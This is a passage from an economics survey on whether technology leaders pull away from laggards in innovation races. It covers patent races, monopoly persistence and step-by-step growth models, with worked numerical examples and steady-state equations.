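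*Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) studies the choice between safe and risky methods in a race where firms pay a running cost and only the firm that is ahead can make the discovery. If both firms use the safe method, they advance at the same speed, so the laggard can never overtake and quits at once. If a risky method is available, the laggard uses it, however low its average return, and quits only when it has fallen too far behind.

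Suppose the prize is 20, the running cost is 1 a year, the discount rate is 5%, and the firm that is ahead has a hazard rate of 0.2 a year. The safe method gains exactly one unit of progress a year. The risky method gains one unit a year on average, with a standard deviation of one unit over a year. Solving Liu's equations for this case shows that the laggard uses the risky method until it is 2 units behind and then quits. With half the standard deviation, it quits when it is 1 unit behind. As the standard deviation approaches zero, the lead needed to make the laggard quit also approaches zero, which is epsilon-preemption.

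When the gap is one unit, the option to gamble raises the value of the laggard's position from 0 to about 1.1 and lowers the value of the leader's from 12 to about 9.1, because the leader now faces competition.

The leader sometimes uses the risky method too. If the risky method is no better on average than the safe one, the leader always uses the safe one. If it is much better, both firms use it throughout. If it is only moderately better, the leader uses the safe method when its lead is small but the risky one when the laggard is close to quitting, because a lucky advance would make the laggard quit.

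Earlier models support the pattern of a cautious leader and a bold laggard. In the two-stage model of *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices*, the leader invests more and the laggard is more likely to take the riskier path. *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance* (Cabral, 2003) gives conditions under which the leader picks a safe technology and the laggard a risky one. *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?* (Cabral and Anderson) shows that if players can choose how much risk to take without changing their average rate of progress, patient players take risks when they are far enough behind and avoid them when they are far enough ahead.

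Taking risks can improve a laggard's chances without narrowing the gap on average, as in Cabral's model of two research paths. If laggards try unusual methods and usually fall further behind, an observer could easily mistake their strategy for an error.

A laggard may also turn to an unusual method because it takes fewer resources. *Two Ways to the Top* (Andrews, 2016) discusses Bednorz and Müller, who in the 1980s were looking for materials that superconduct at higher temperatures at an IBM laboratory in Zurich. Most of the field was working on organic compounds, in which neither of them was an expert. They tried perovskites, a class of metal oxides, instead and beat the existing temperature record.

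In Andrews's model, a firm can use a standard method, which costs more the further behind the firm is, or a "crazy" method, which is less likely to succeed but costs the same at any distance. A single success with either method makes the laggard the new leader. Once the gap is large enough, the laggard switches to the crazy method, and further growth in the lead no longer discourages it. If the crazy method becomes cheaper, a distant laggard works harder, but both firms work less hard when the gap is small, because falling far behind then hurts the laggard less and a big lead is worth less to the leader.

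## Who gains more from the next advance, the leader or the laggard?

In most patent-race models, firms earn nothing until one of them wins. A real technology leader is usually already selling a product, so its next advance may protect the profits from that product or merely replace them. In the early 1980s, economists disagreed about whether this gives a leader a stronger or weaker incentive to innovate than its rivals have.

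### Protecting a monopoly or replacing it

Gilbert and Newbery started the dispute with *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982). In their model, a monopolist and a possible entrant bid for a patent that would let the entrant into the market. Suppose the monopoly is worth 10, and the market would be worth 3 to each firm if the entrant got in. The entrant will bid up to 3. The monopolist will bid up to 10 − 3 = 7, so it wins and pays 3. It will do this even if it has no use for the new technology.

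When total industry profit is higher with one dominant firm, the leader has more to gain from staying ahead than the laggard has from drawing level, so the leader can outbid the laggard for the next advance. For example, a monopoly might earn 10, while two competing firms earn only 6 between them. Economists call this the joint-profit effect.

Reinganum (1983), in *Uncertain innovation and the persistence of monopoly*, reached the opposite conclusion for radical innovations, which are so much better than the old technology that the winner takes the whole market. Suppose the incumbent earns 6 from its current product and the innovation would bring in 10. Compared with no innovation, the incumbent gains 4 and an entrant 10. Because of this replacement effect, a firm already earning high profits gains less from an innovation, since part of the new profit only replaces what it was already earning.

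The 7 and the 4 come from different comparisons. In the auction, somebody is certain to get the patent, so the incumbent compares winning with losing to the entrant. A radical innovation is then worth 10 to the incumbent as well, since losing would leave it with nothing. The 4 matters when nobody knows how long the discovery will take, as in Reinganum's model. The incumbent keeps earning 6 until someone succeeds. If it slows its research a little, it is less likely to win, but it can expect to keep its current profits for longer.

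We can see how much this matters by putting both cases into an uncertain race for a single innovation, after which profits stay fixed. We treat the profits as yearly amounts, discount them at 10%, and assume that a hazard rate of *x* costs 100*x*² a year.

| | Minor innovation | Radical innovation |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent's profit before anyone succeeds | 10 | 6 |
| Profits if the incumbent succeeds (incumbent, entrant) | 10, 0 | 10, 0 |
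| Profits if the entrant succeeds (incumbent, entrant) | 3, 3 | 0, 10 |
| Gain from winning rather than losing (incumbent, entrant) | 7, 3 | 10, 10 |
| Hazard rates in the uncertain race (incumbent, entrant) | 0.144, 0.120 | 0.320, 0.352 |
| Incumbent's chance of winning | 54% | 48% |

Under uncertainty, the incumbent still works harder for the minor innovation, but it wins only slightly more than half the time, whereas in the auction it would always win. With the radical innovation the entrant works harder, though only by 10%. If only one of the two firms could do research, the difference would be much larger, because the entrant would choose a hazard rate of 0.232 and the incumbent 0.124. The incumbent has less reason to wait when a rival is close behind, since it can't count on continuing to earn 6 a year.

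Reinganum also showed that the entrant invests more than the incumbent in some innovations that are less than radical. As the innovation becomes less radical, the joint-profit effect grows until it outweighs the replacement effect.

Vickers accepted Reinganum's result but doubted that uncertainty alone explained the disagreement. In Gilbert and Newbery's auction only the winner pays, while in real research the loser's money is spent too. The order of bidding then matters. Suppose the incumbent gains 7 from winning and the entrant gains 3. If the incumbent bids first, it must spend 3 to deter the entrant. If the entrant bids first, it spends nothing, because it knows that the incumbent would outbid it, and the incumbent wins for almost nothing. If they bid at the same time, both randomize their bids, and the incumbent wins 79% of the time.

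Gilbert and Newbery later gave an example where research involves no luck but the challenger is still more likely to win. Conversely, an incumbent might keep a rival out of an uncertain race if it could commit to its research spending first. Certainty about the outcome of research is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the incumbent to win.

### Limits on keeping rivals out

The incumbent's advantage in the auction also shrinks if there are several ways into the market. Vickers considers a case in which any one of *N* patents would let the entrant in. The incumbent then has to win them all, at a price of 3 each, to protect a gain of 7. Buying two patents for 6 is worthwhile, but buying three for 9 is not. If new opportunities keep turning up, the incumbent has to keep paying.

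Several incumbents may also fail to act together. Suppose two firms each earn 3, and a third firm's entry would leave all three with 1.8 each. Each incumbent would pay up to 1.2 to keep the newcomer out, but the newcomer would pay up to 1.8 to get in. Together the incumbents would lose 2.4, so they could outbid the newcomer through a joint venture. Vickers finds that incumbents have a reason to form one only if the patent doesn't offer a large cost reduction.

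Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that the winner could sell the patent. Two competing firms would make only 6 between them, so an entrant that won would do better to sell the patent to the incumbent for, say, 5. Winning would then bring the entrant 5 and save the incumbent 5. Both would have the same incentive to win, so the firm that was better at research would do so. Vickers thought the objection would rarely apply, because competition authorities would be unlikely to allow a sale that preserved a monopoly.

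An incumbent can commit to research before its rivals decide, for instance by building laboratories or hiring researchers. What it gains by doing so depends on how easily others can enter. Etro's *Innovation by Leaders* (2004) studies this for radical innovations. If the number of rivals is fixed, they race harder when the incumbent does, so the incumbent commits to a low level of research, which slows everyone down and prolongs its monopoly.

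With free entry, new firms enter until there is no profit left in entering, so the total hazard rate is the same whatever the incumbent does. The incumbent's own research no longer shortens the life of its monopoly, and the replacement effect disappears.

The incumbent then invests more than any entrant. If a hazard rate of *x* costs β*x*²/2, the prize is *V* and joining the race costs *F*, Etro's conditions give

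entrant's hazard rate = (*V* − *F*)/β, and incumbent's hazard rate = *V*/β.

With a prize of 100 and an entry cost of 20, the incumbent's hazard rate is 25% higher than each entrant's. Etro concludes that if incumbents can commit in this way, a market with a lasting leader may be open to competition, while one where the lead constantly changes hands must have barriers to entry. With many entrants, though, the incumbent can invest more than any single entrant and still be unlikely to make the next discovery.

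### How fiercely the firms compete for customers

Vickers also modelled a series of patent races, in which each innovation changes the firms' positions before the next race begins. Intense competition for customers tends to make one firm increasingly dominant, whereas milder competition can lead to "action-reaction", in which the firms take turns in the lead.

Suppose the leader can make a product for 4 per unit and the laggard for 6, and they bid once for a method that would cut the cost to 2. At a price of *p*, customers buy 20 − *p* units. If the firms undercut each other on price, the one with the lower cost gets all the sales, at a price just below its rival's cost. With the new method, the leader would sell 14 units at about 6 and earn a profit of about 56. The laggard would sell 16 units at about 4 and earn about 32. Either would earn nothing if the other got the method, so the leader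 can outbid the laggard.

Now suppose each firm decides how much to produce, and the price adjusts until everything is sold. Competition is milder, because the firm with higher costs still makes a profit. Compared with losing the auction, winning the method adds 32.0 to the leader's profit and 33.3 to the laggard's, so the laggard wins and becomes the new leader.

The difference comes from the industry's total profit. With price-cutting, the industry earns more when the high-cost firm's costs stay at 6, because the other firm can then charge more. With milder competition, it earns slightly more when the high-cost firm's costs fall to 4, because the firms together save on production. How hard AI developers compete on price is therefore relevant to whether one of them can pull away.

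### Endless rivalry between two firms

Budd and colleagues applied this kind of reasoning to continuing competition between two firms. In their model, profits depend on a single number, the state variable, which shows which firm is ahead and by how much. It might represent the difference in the firms' costs or in the quality of their products. Each firm works to move the number in its own favour, but luck also affects it.

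They found that the state tends to move in the direction in which the firms' joint payoff is greater. To see why, suppose a slightly bigger gap would raise the value of the leader's position from 60 to 66 and lower the laggard's from 30 to 26. The leader then has 6 at stake and the laggard 4, so the leader works harder. The joint value rises from 90 to 92. If the laggard's position would instead fall to 22, it would have 8 at stake and would work harder than the leader, and the joint value would be lower with the bigger gap. If *z* is the gap, and *L* and *F* are the values of the leader's and laggard's positions, the leader works harder when

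d*L*/d*z* > −d*F*/d*z*, which is the same as d(*L* + *F*)/d*z* > 0.

The joint payoff is both firms' profits minus the cost of their effort. The joint-profit effect favours the leader if total profit grows as the gap widens, and the laggard if it shrinks.

The cost of effort can favour either the leader or the laggard. Firms compete hardest where a small change in position makes a large difference to profits, so they save money by moving away from that point. If it is close to equality, the saving gives the leader more reason to work, and the firms tend to drift apart. If it is at a larger gap, for example where the laggard is about to lose its last customers, the saving favours the laggard.

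Budd and colleagues also identify endpoint effects. When the gap is as large as it can be, the leader cannot extend its lead, and the firms can reduce their effort. The prospect of doing so makes extreme positions more attractive and favours the leader.

The last effect, which Budd and colleagues found by computer simulation, is self-reinforcing. The firms' spending on effort in each position influences where the competition is heading, which in turn influences how hard they work. Suppose both firms expect to spend heavily when one is ahead and little when they are level. Their combined value is then higher when they are level, so the laggard has more at stake and works harder, and both firms may go on spending heavily until they are level again. In some equilibria this effect makes the laggard work harder than the leader, even though every other effect favours the leader.

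### When do firms work hardest?

Rasmusen removes the joint-profit effect by keeping total benefits the same whoever is ahead. In the model, a firm can only be ahead, level or behind. With one period left, the leader and the laggard exert the same effort, because both are competing over the difference between a lead and a tie. Both would work harder if they were level, since a level firm can gain the lead or fall behind.

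This makes the leader work harder in the period before. Suppose that in the last period a firm gets a benefit of 8 if it is ahead, 5 if it is level and 2 if it is behind. Suppose also that each firm spends 2 on effort if they are level and 1 if they are not. After effort costs, the three positions are worth 7, 3 and 1. The leader would therefore lose 4 if it were caught, while the laggard would gain only 2 by catching up. Without effort costs, both amounts would be 3.

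Rasmusen abandoned the paper and notes that the proof for longer races has a flaw, so only the results for one and two periods are reliable. The pattern also depends on laggards having to catch up before they can take the lead. If a single success always put a laggard in front, both firms would exert the same effort in every position.

Hörner (2004), in *A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead*, shows that competition need not be fiercest when firms are closest. In his model of an endless race between two firms, a firm invests when it is far enough ahead, to put its lead out of its rival's reach. It also invests when it is behind, to regain the lead and to stop its rival from getting that far ahead. If this is right, a comfortable leader may spend heavily even when no rival is about to catch it, and close rivals may invest less for a while even though the race continues.

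### Learning by selling

A firm can also improve its future position by selling more today. *The Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing* (Cabral and Riordan, 1994) models two firms that sell somewhat different products and set prices for one buyer after another. Each sale lowers the seller's future costs, so cutting the price to win a sale is a kind of investment. The paper examines whether the leader is more likely to win the next sale, and whether its chance rises with the size of its lead.

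Both are true if the firms care either very little or a great deal about the future. A firm that ignores the future has no reason to give up profit to gain experience, but the leader can still charge less because its costs are lower. For firms that look ahead, Cabral later attributed the result to a joint payoff that grows with the gap, as in the model of Budd and colleagues.

Between these extremes, leaders do not always have the advantage. Cabral and Riordan construct counterexamples in which a firm reaches its lowest possible cost after two sales. A laggard in such a market can benefit from still being able to lower its costs when the leader has nothing left to learn.

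Cabral and Riordan find that learning can also leave both firms worse off than if neither could learn, even though society gains from the lower costs. This happens when a longer lead always makes the next sale more likely, because the firms lose more by competing for early sales than they gain from learning.

### A general rule and its exceptions

Athey and Schmutzler (2001), in *Investment and market dominance*, look for conditions that cover many kinds of competition and any number of firms. They show that leaders invest at least as much as laggards if:

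- investment by one firm reduces its rivals' incentive to invest;
- a firm has less incentive to invest the further its rivals have advanced;
- a firm has more incentive to invest the further it has advanced itself;
- investment doesn't cost leaders too much more than laggards.

The result applies to firms that ignore the future or fix their investment plans in advance. The firms must also differ only in how far they have advanced, so that if two firms swapped positions, they would also swap behaviour.

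These conditions hold in many standard models because a firm's profit is the number of units it sells times its margin on each unit. Suppose the leader sells 60 units with a margin of 6, and the laggard sells 40 with a margin of 4. If an improvement adds 5 units to a firm's sales and 0.5 to its margin, the leader's profit rises from 360 to 422.5 and the laggard's from 160 to 202.5. The improvement is worth 62.5 to the leader and 42.5 to the laggard, because the leader earns the extra margin on more units and makes more on each additional sale.

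Athey and Schmutzler show that investing more increases a firm's market share if sales and margins change in proportion to each firm's progress and the market doesn't grow when all firms improve equally. If the market does grow, a leader could invest more than its rivals and still lose share.

They also describe two kinds of exception. The leader's investment may be less effective, for instance because the leader has already made the easiest improvements. A radical technology can also make the leader's investment less effective, if earlier expertise is of little use. Suppose the leader is at level 5 and the laggard at level 2, and a new technology would take either to level 7 at the same cost. The leader would gain two levels and the laggard five.

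The other exception is that firms may behave differently if they respond to each other and care enough about the future, because each then has to consider how its progress will change its rivals' later investment. Athey and Schmutzler prove that leaders still invest more in a benchmark case with two firms and quadratic payoffs, but they find no equally general rule for patient firms.

### What the profit pattern leaves open

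If firms care little about the future, face the same research costs and advance one step at a time, the firm whose profit would rise more with its next step invests more. Whether that is the leader or the laggard depends on how profits change with the gap between them.

When products are identical in Aghion and colleagues' model, only a firm that is ahead earns a profit. A leader five steps ahead would gain extra profit equal to about 6% of customers' spending from its next advance. The laggard would gain nothing, even if it drew level in one jump, so it would do no research if it considered only its immediate profit. Total profit would rise with every step the leader took.

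A laggard that looks ahead may still compete, because drawing level gives it a chance to take the lead, and level firms have a strong reason to escape neck-and-neck competition. In that model, laggards repeatedly catch up. With the same profits, a leader could therefore go unchallenged or be caught often, depending on how patient the firms are and how far a single success takes the laggard.

Whether the gap grows depends on more than profits. In Cabral's model of two research paths, a leader that is far enough ahead tends to pull away even though total profit is the same whatever the size of the gap.

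## Why do laggards catch up in step-by-step innovation models?

In the best-known step-by-step model, a laggard catches up with a single success, even from thirty steps behind. The model's assumptions therefore partly explain why laggards repeatedly catch up. The other part of the explanation is their incentive to do research, since a laggard that did none could catch up only by copying.

Economists developed step-by-step models to study economic growth. In most growth models of the early 1990s, each innovation came from an outsider that replaced the existing monopolist. Stronger competition slowed growth in those models because it reduced the expected profits from innovating, yet several studies of real firms found more innovation where competition was stronger. *Competition and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and Vickers, 1997) instead gave each industry two lasting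 rivals and limited the gap between them to one step. Aghion and colleagues then removed this limit, so a leader can keep innovating and extend its lead.

### Two rivals in every industry

Their model has many industries with two firms each. Customers spend the same total amount on every industry and divide it between the two firms' products based on price. If both firms cut their costs by 10%, both prices fall by 10% and neither firm's profit changes. Profit therefore depends only on the firms' relative costs, and so on the technology gap between them.

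The size of this effect depends on how similar the products are, which Aghion and colleagues measure with a number α between 0 and 1. At α = 1, customers see the products as identical and buy only the cheaper one. At lower values, they also buy some of the more expensive one. Two level firms each keep (1 − α)/(2 − α) of customers' spending as profit, which is a half at α = 0, a third at α = 0.5 and nothing at α = 1. The table gives profits for a step that cuts costs by about 12%.

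| Gap | Profits when products differ, α = 0.5 (leader, laggard) | Profits when products are identical, α = 1 (leader, laggard) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (level) | 33%, 33% | 0%, 0% |
| 1 step | 35%, 32% | 12%, 0% |
| 5 steps | 42%, 25% | 47%, 0% |
| 10 steps | 52%, 19% | 72%, 0% |

Whenever α is above zero, the two firms' total profit is lowest when they are level. As in the model of Budd and colleagues, this joint-profit effect favours the leader. But a laggard in this model can close the whole gap at once, so it also has a strong incentive to innovate.

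### One success closes any gap

The leader's Bellman equation appeared in the first section. For a laggard that is *n* steps behind, the equation is

*r* V(−*n*) = π(−*n*) + [x(−*n*) + *h*] [V(0) − V(−*n*)] − x(*n*) [V(−*n*) − V(−*n*−1)] − β x(−*n*)²/2

The second term on the right reflects the one-jump assumption that both research and imitation take the laggard from −*n* straight to zero. The third term is the laggard's loss when the leader moves another step ahead.

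A level firm can gain a lead or fall one step behind. If *X* is its rival's effort, then

*r* V(0) = π(0) + x(0) [V(1) − V(0)] − *X* [V(0) − V(−1)] − β x(0)²/2

In equilibrium both level firms make the same effort, so *X* = x(0).

If a laggard's research and imitation together give it a hazard rate of catching up of 0.2 a year, it draws level after five years on average, whether it is one step behind or thirty. The model is "step-by-step" only in that a laggard needs one success to draw level and another to take the lead.

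Aghion and colleagues state the one-jump assumption in a footnote, and descriptions of the model can easily give a different impression. In its scientific background to the 2025 prize that Aghion and Howitt shared, the Nobel Prize committee wrote that a lagging firm has to catch up "rung-by-rung".

In their later survey, Aghion and colleagues justify the rule against leapfrogging by supposing that innovators acquire tacit knowledge, which a rival can't copy without doing its own research. This is a good reason to assume that a laggard can't build directly on the leader's work, but a weaker one to assume that a single success makes up for thirty missed steps, since the leader presumably learned something at each step. Catching up in one jump is more plausible if the newest method makes the older ones irrelevant, so that a laggard can learn it without learning them first.

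The assumption also makes a long lead less valuable. A leader keeps the extra profit from another step only until the laggard draws level, which erases the whole lead. If the step adds 6 a year to profit, the discount rate is 3% and the laggard draws level at a hazard rate of 0.2 a year, the extra profit is worth about 26, instead of the 200 it would be worth if the laggard never caught up. Leaders still innovate because the extra profit starts immediately.

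### How much of the time are the firms level?

The gap can grow for a while between one catch-up and the next. To work out how often it gets large, Aghion and colleagues look for a steady state, in which as many industries move into each gap as move out of it. If μ(*n*) is the share of industries with a gap of *n*, then

2x(0) μ(0) = [x(−1) + *h*] μ(1) + [x(−2) + *h*] μ(2) + …

The left side counts industries that stop being level because one of the two firms succeeds. The right side counts those that become level because a laggard catches up, from any distance. For the larger gaps,

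[x(1) + x(−1) + *h*] μ(1) = 2x(0) μ(0)

[x(*n*) + x(−*n*) + *h*] μ(*n*) = x(*n*−1) μ(*n*−1), for gaps of two or more.

An industry can reach a gap of three only from a gap of two, but it can leave a gap of three either when the leader moves further ahead or when the laggard draws level. The shares are also the fractions of time that a single pair of firms spends at each gap in the long run.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that level firms each have a hazard rate of 0.3, leaders and laggards each have 0.2 at every gap, and *h* is 0.1. A leader then has a 0.2/(0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 40% chance of gaining another step before the laggard draws level. The firms spend a third of their time level, 40% one step apart, 16% two steps apart, 6% three steps apart and 4% more than three steps apart. Long leads are rare because the laggard can draw level at any moment.

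In the full model effort varies, and Aghion and colleagues find approximate formulas for it when each step is very small. If the products differ (α below 1), every extra step changes profits by about the same amount. Leaders then work as hard as level firms do, whatever the size of the gap. A laggard that is *n* steps behind works *n* times as hard, because one success wins back all *n* steps.

The laggard works harder than the leader, a pattern called action-reaction, and the difference grows with the gap. A firm ten steps behind exerts ten times the leader's effort. With negligible imitation, the model's formulas imply that the firms are level 41% of the time, one step apart for another 41%, two steps apart for 14% and further apart for only 4%. The laggard keeps trying because the model assumes that a single success closes the whole gap. A distant laggard would gain much less from a success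 that closed only one step.

The result is very different if the products are identical. Drawing level then brings no immediate profit, and when steps are very small, the prospect of a lead later is worth little. Laggards do almost no research, so nearly all catching up comes from imitation. If *x* is the effort of leaders and level firms, the firms are level for a share of the time equal to

1/(1 + 2*x*/*h*).

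This is a third if *x* equals *h*, and less than 5% if *x* is ten times *h*. The leader invests more than the laggard, a pattern called increasing dominance, but the industry still returns to level whenever the laggard copies the leader. Without imitation, a leader in this case would face hardly any threat.

### Escaping from competition

A level firm has a particularly strong reason to innovate when competition for customers is fierce. Aghion and colleagues call this the escape-competition effect. In the first table, moving one step ahead raises a level firm's profit by less than 2% of customers' spending when the products differ and by 12% when they are identical. Most of the difference comes from what the firm earns if it fails to innovate.

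The survey illustrates this with price collusion. A leader has no reason to share its profit, but two level firms both gain if they can agree to keep prices high. Suppose a leader earns 10 a year and a laggard earns nothing. If level firms collude perfectly, each earns 5, so drawing level and moving ahead each add 5 a year. If they can't collude at all, each earns nothing, so moving ahead adds 10 and drawing level adds nothing at first.

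Fiercer competition therefore encourages level firms to innovate, but it may discourage laggards, especially impatient ones. Level firms that work harder stop being level sooner, and laggards that work less hard take longer to catch up, so one firm is ahead more of the time. This agrees with Vickers's finding that intense competition tends to favour a dominant firm.

Level firms also matter more for progress because there are two of them. Only a success by a leader or a level firm improves the best technology in the industry, while a laggard's success reproduces what the leader already has. With equal effort everywhere, the frontier would advance twice as fast when the firms are level. In general, the number of frontier advances per year is

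2x(0) μ(0) + x(1) μ(1) + x(2) μ(2) + …

and the economy's growth rate is this number multiplied by the logarithm of the step size.

### The case with a maximum gap of one step

The model can be solved exactly if the gap can't exceed one step, as in the 1997 paper. *Catching-up or leapfrogging?* (Encaoua and Ulph, 2000) gives three possible reasons for such a limit. A second step might cost the leader too much, a leader that is further ahead might be easy to imitate, or patents might protect only the newest technology. *Stepwise Innovation by an Oligopoly* (Gilbert, Riis and Riis, 2017) keeps the limit while extending the model to more than two rivals.

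A leader that can't extend its lead does no research, so in this case the follower does more research than the leader by assumption. Aghion and colleagues use this case to approximate very large innovations, where a single step brings the leader nearly all the profit available, so it would have little reason to take another.

Let *x* be a level firm's effort and *y* the follower's. Each firm's effort equals its gain from success divided by β, so V(1) − V(0) = β*x* and V(0) − V(−1) = β*y*. If we subtract the level firm's Bellman equation from the leader's, and the follower's from the level firm's, we get

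*x*²/2 + (*r* + *h*)*x* = *A*

*y*²/2 + (*r* + *h* + *x*)*y* = *B* + *x*²/2

where *A* is the extra profit from moving ahead and *B* the extra profit from drawing level, both divided by β.

The first equation does not contain *y* because two expected losses cancel when we compare the leader's position with a level firm's. The leader faces an expected loss of β*xy* a year from the follower's research, and a level firm faces the same expected loss because its rival may get ahead. Imitation hurts only the leader, so *h* reduces the value of a lead in the same way as a higher discount rate. In the second equation, *x*²/2 represents the value of competing for the lead once the firms are level, which gives the follower a reason to do research even if *B* is zero.

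Suppose *r* = 0.05, *A* = 0.08 and *B* = 0.02. Without imitation, the first equation gives *x* = −0.05 + √(0.0025 + 0.16) = 0.353, and the second then gives *y* = 0.169. The firms are level for a share (*y* + *h*)/(2*x* + *y* + *h*) of the time.

| | *h* = 0 | *h* = 0.5 | *h* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level firm's effort | 0.353 | 0.130 | 0.039 |
| Follower's effort | 0.169 | 0.041 | 0.010 |
| Average length of a lead | 5.9 years | 1.8 years | 6 months |
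| Share of catch-ups due to imitation | 0% | 92% | 99.5% |
| Share of time level | 19% | 68% | 96% |
| Frontier advances per year | 0.136 | 0.176 | 0.074 |

Imitation makes both firms work less hard, but it also brings them level more often, and at first the second effect is larger. If both firms had kept the efforts in the first column when *h* rose to 0.5, they would have been level 49% of the time, and the frontier would have advanced 0.344 times a year. The fall in effort cancels most, but not all, of the increase in the frontier's rate of advance.

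As *h* rises further, leads become too short to be worth winning. In this example, progress peaks at 0.183 advances a year when *h* is about 0.34, and it is slower than with no imitation once *h* exceeds about 0.91. At *h* = 2, the firms are almost always level, and they stay level for 13 years on average because neither tries hard to get ahead. Frequent catching up therefore does not always mean that the firms are competing hard.

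The next table uses the same equations to compare different degrees of competition. It keeps the sum of *A* and *B* at 0.10 and varies only the profit of a level firm. The first three results are for a market without imitation.

| | Level firm earns half of a leader's profit | Level firm earns a fifth | Level firm earns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level firm's effort | 0.270 | 0.353 | 0.400 |
| Follower's effort | 0.205 | 0.169 | 0.152 |
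| Share of time level | 27% | 19% | 16% |
| Frontier advances per year, *h* = 0 | 0.148 | 0.136 | 0.128 |
| Frontier advances per year, *h* = 0.5 | 0.131 | 0.176 | 0.197 |

Without imitation, fiercer competition slows progress, because the firms are level too rarely for their extra effort at those times to compensate. When the imitation parameter *h* is 0.5, imitation brings the firms level often enough for fiercer competition to speed up progress.

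In the last column, the follower exerts an effort of 0.152 only for the chance to take the lead later, so its effort depends on how patient it is. If the discount rate were 50% instead of 5%, the follower's effort without imitation would fall to 0.021, and the average lead would last 47 years instead of less than seven.

Encaoua and Ulph also let a successful follower leapfrog the leader with some probability. If half of the follower's successes did this in the example with *A* = 0.08, *B* = 0.02 and no imitation, the follower's effort would rise from 0.169 to 0.212, because its next success might put it in front. A level firm's effort would fall from 0.353 to 0.241, because a leader could fall behind after a single success by the follower. The frontier would advance 0.174 times a year instead of 0.136, since a leapfrogging follower improves the best technology too. Aghion and colleagues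 say their results would hold with minor changes if a successful laggard gained a small lead instead of drawing exactly level.

### Realistic growth rates

In the full model, where the gap has no limit, Aghion and colleagues chose values that roughly match the American economy after the Second World War. With time measured in years, they set the discount rate at *r* = 0.03, the step size at 1.135 and the cost parameter at β = 0.8. Without imitation, these values give growth of 2% a year and research spending of 2.5% of national income, averaged over all values of α.

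With these values, a hazard rate of 0.5 costs a firm the equivalent of 10% of its industry's annual sales. Growth of 2% requires the frontier in a typical industry to advance about once every six years. To solve the model by computer, Aghion and colleagues assumed that leaders do no research once the gap reaches a set maximum. They then raised that maximum until firms spent less than 0.1% of their time close to it.

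In one step-by-step model, level firms do more research than leaders because an extra step adds most to a firm's value when the two firms are about equal. Competition increases as their products become more similar. Level firms then do more research and spend less of their time level. A laggard's research first rises and then falls, but it doesn't reach zero even when the products are identical.

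Aghion and colleagues tried step sizes from 1.03 to 4, along with other discount rates and research costs. Introducing a little competition always increased growth, because without competition (α = 0) a lead brings no extra profit and nobody does research. More competition eventually reduced growth only if steps were very large and imitation was limited. Steps that large would not fit the data on growth and research spending.

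A little imitation usually raised growth, but it slowed growth when the products were close to identical and the steps not too large. Very easy imitation always brought growth close to zero, because a firm would lose its lead almost as soon as it had won it, and a laggard would soon catch up without trying.

These numbers make the growth results more credible but provide little evidence about whether real leaders pull away. Aghion and colleagues matched two averages for the whole economy and used no data on the size of technological gaps or how long laggards take to close them. Economists later tested a different part of the model by comparing its predictions about competition with data on British firms.

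### Keeping an innovation on the shelf

The basic model assumes that a leader uses every innovation it makes. But a leader might prefer to keep an innovation out of its products if rivals could learn the technology by examining them. Aghion and colleagues considered a version in which a successful laggard reaches only the best technology that the leader has put to use. In that version, a leader with an unused innovation stays ahead even after the laggard succeeds.

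A firm that shelves an innovation gives up the profit it would bring now. With identical products and the usual step size, a firm's first step ahead raises its profit by 12% of customers' spending, but going from ten steps to eleven adds only about 3% of that spending. A firm far ahead therefore loses little by waiting. A firm whose only lead comes from the shelved innovation would keep earning the same as a firm level with its rival.

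The numerical results fit this reasoning. Leaders sometimes shelve innovations in equilibrium, but never when their latest innovation puts them only one step ahead of the follower, and never in the case where the maximum gap is one step. Shelving did not change the conclusions about competition and growth in any case Aghion and colleagues examined. But if leaders shelve innovations, the gap between the products on sale will be smaller than the gap between the firms' technologies, and a laggard that seems to have caught up may still be behind.

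### When distance makes catching up harder

Aghion and colleagues accept that it might be more realistic for a laggard to find catching up harder the further behind it is. In another version of the model, they therefore changed the hazard rate of a laggard *n* steps behind to

[x(−*n*) + *h*] e^(−ξ*n*),

where ξ is a positive number. If ξ = 0.1, a laggard whose effort and imitation would otherwise bring it level in five years on average needs 5.5 years from one step behind, nearly 14 years from ten steps behind and about 100 years from thirty.

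Leaders and level firms do more research in this version than in the basic model, because each extra step now makes the lead safer as well as more profitable. Laggards do less, because the same effort gives them a smaller chance of success, so the firms are level less often. Competition becomes more likely to slow growth, and imitation more likely to speed it up, because firms that are seldom level have more to gain from anything that makes them level again. Piazza and Zheng also study innovation that costs followers more the further behind they are. In their model, the economy can settle into fast growth with only followers innovating, or slow growth with leaders innovating too. Higher monopoly profits or longer patents make the slow outcome more likely.

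Aghion and colleagues report that their version produces much the same general pattern of results as one in which a laggard needs *n* successes to close a gap of *n* steps. One important difference is that in their version, even with the lower hazard rate, a distant laggard erases the entire gap with a single success. If it had to close the gap gradually, the leader could respond after each step.

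## What happens when a laggard must close the gap one step at a time?

In the main model of Aghion and colleagues, one success brings a laggard level with the leader, however far behind it was. Under the alternative, one-step catch-up, each success closes a single step. A laggard must draw level before it can lead under both rules, but leads can grow under one and not the other, even if every firm works equally hard under both.

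### The same efforts under two rules

Suppose a leader advances at a hazard rate of 0.30 a year and a laggard at 0.25, including advances it makes by copying. When the two firms are level, each advances at 0.30.

With one-step catch-up, the gap grows on average by 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.05 steps a year, however large it already is. The laggard will sometimes catch up by luck, but less and less often. The chance that the leader is never caught is 17% when it is one step ahead, 60% at five steps and 84% at ten.

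With one-jump catch-up, the laggard draws level after four years on average, whatever the gap.

| | One-step catch-up | One-jump catch-up |
|---|---|---|
| Laggard advances at 0.25: share of time level | Falls towards zero | 29% |
| Laggard advances at 0.25: average gap when one firm leads | Grows without limit | 2.2 steps |
| Laggard advances at 0.35: share of time level | 8% | 37% |
| Laggard advances at 0.35: average gap when one firm leads | 7 steps | 1.9 steps |

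In the last two rows the laggard is faster than the leader, so the gap no longer grows forever under one-step catch-up. But long leads remain common, because a laggard seven steps behind needs about 140 years on average to catch up if the gap closes by 0.05 steps a year.

The reason for the difference is visible in the flows between gaps. With μ(*n*) again the share of time spent at a gap of *n*, one-step catch-up requires

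x(*n*) μ(*n*) = [x(−*n*−1) + *h*] μ(*n*+1), for gaps of one or more,

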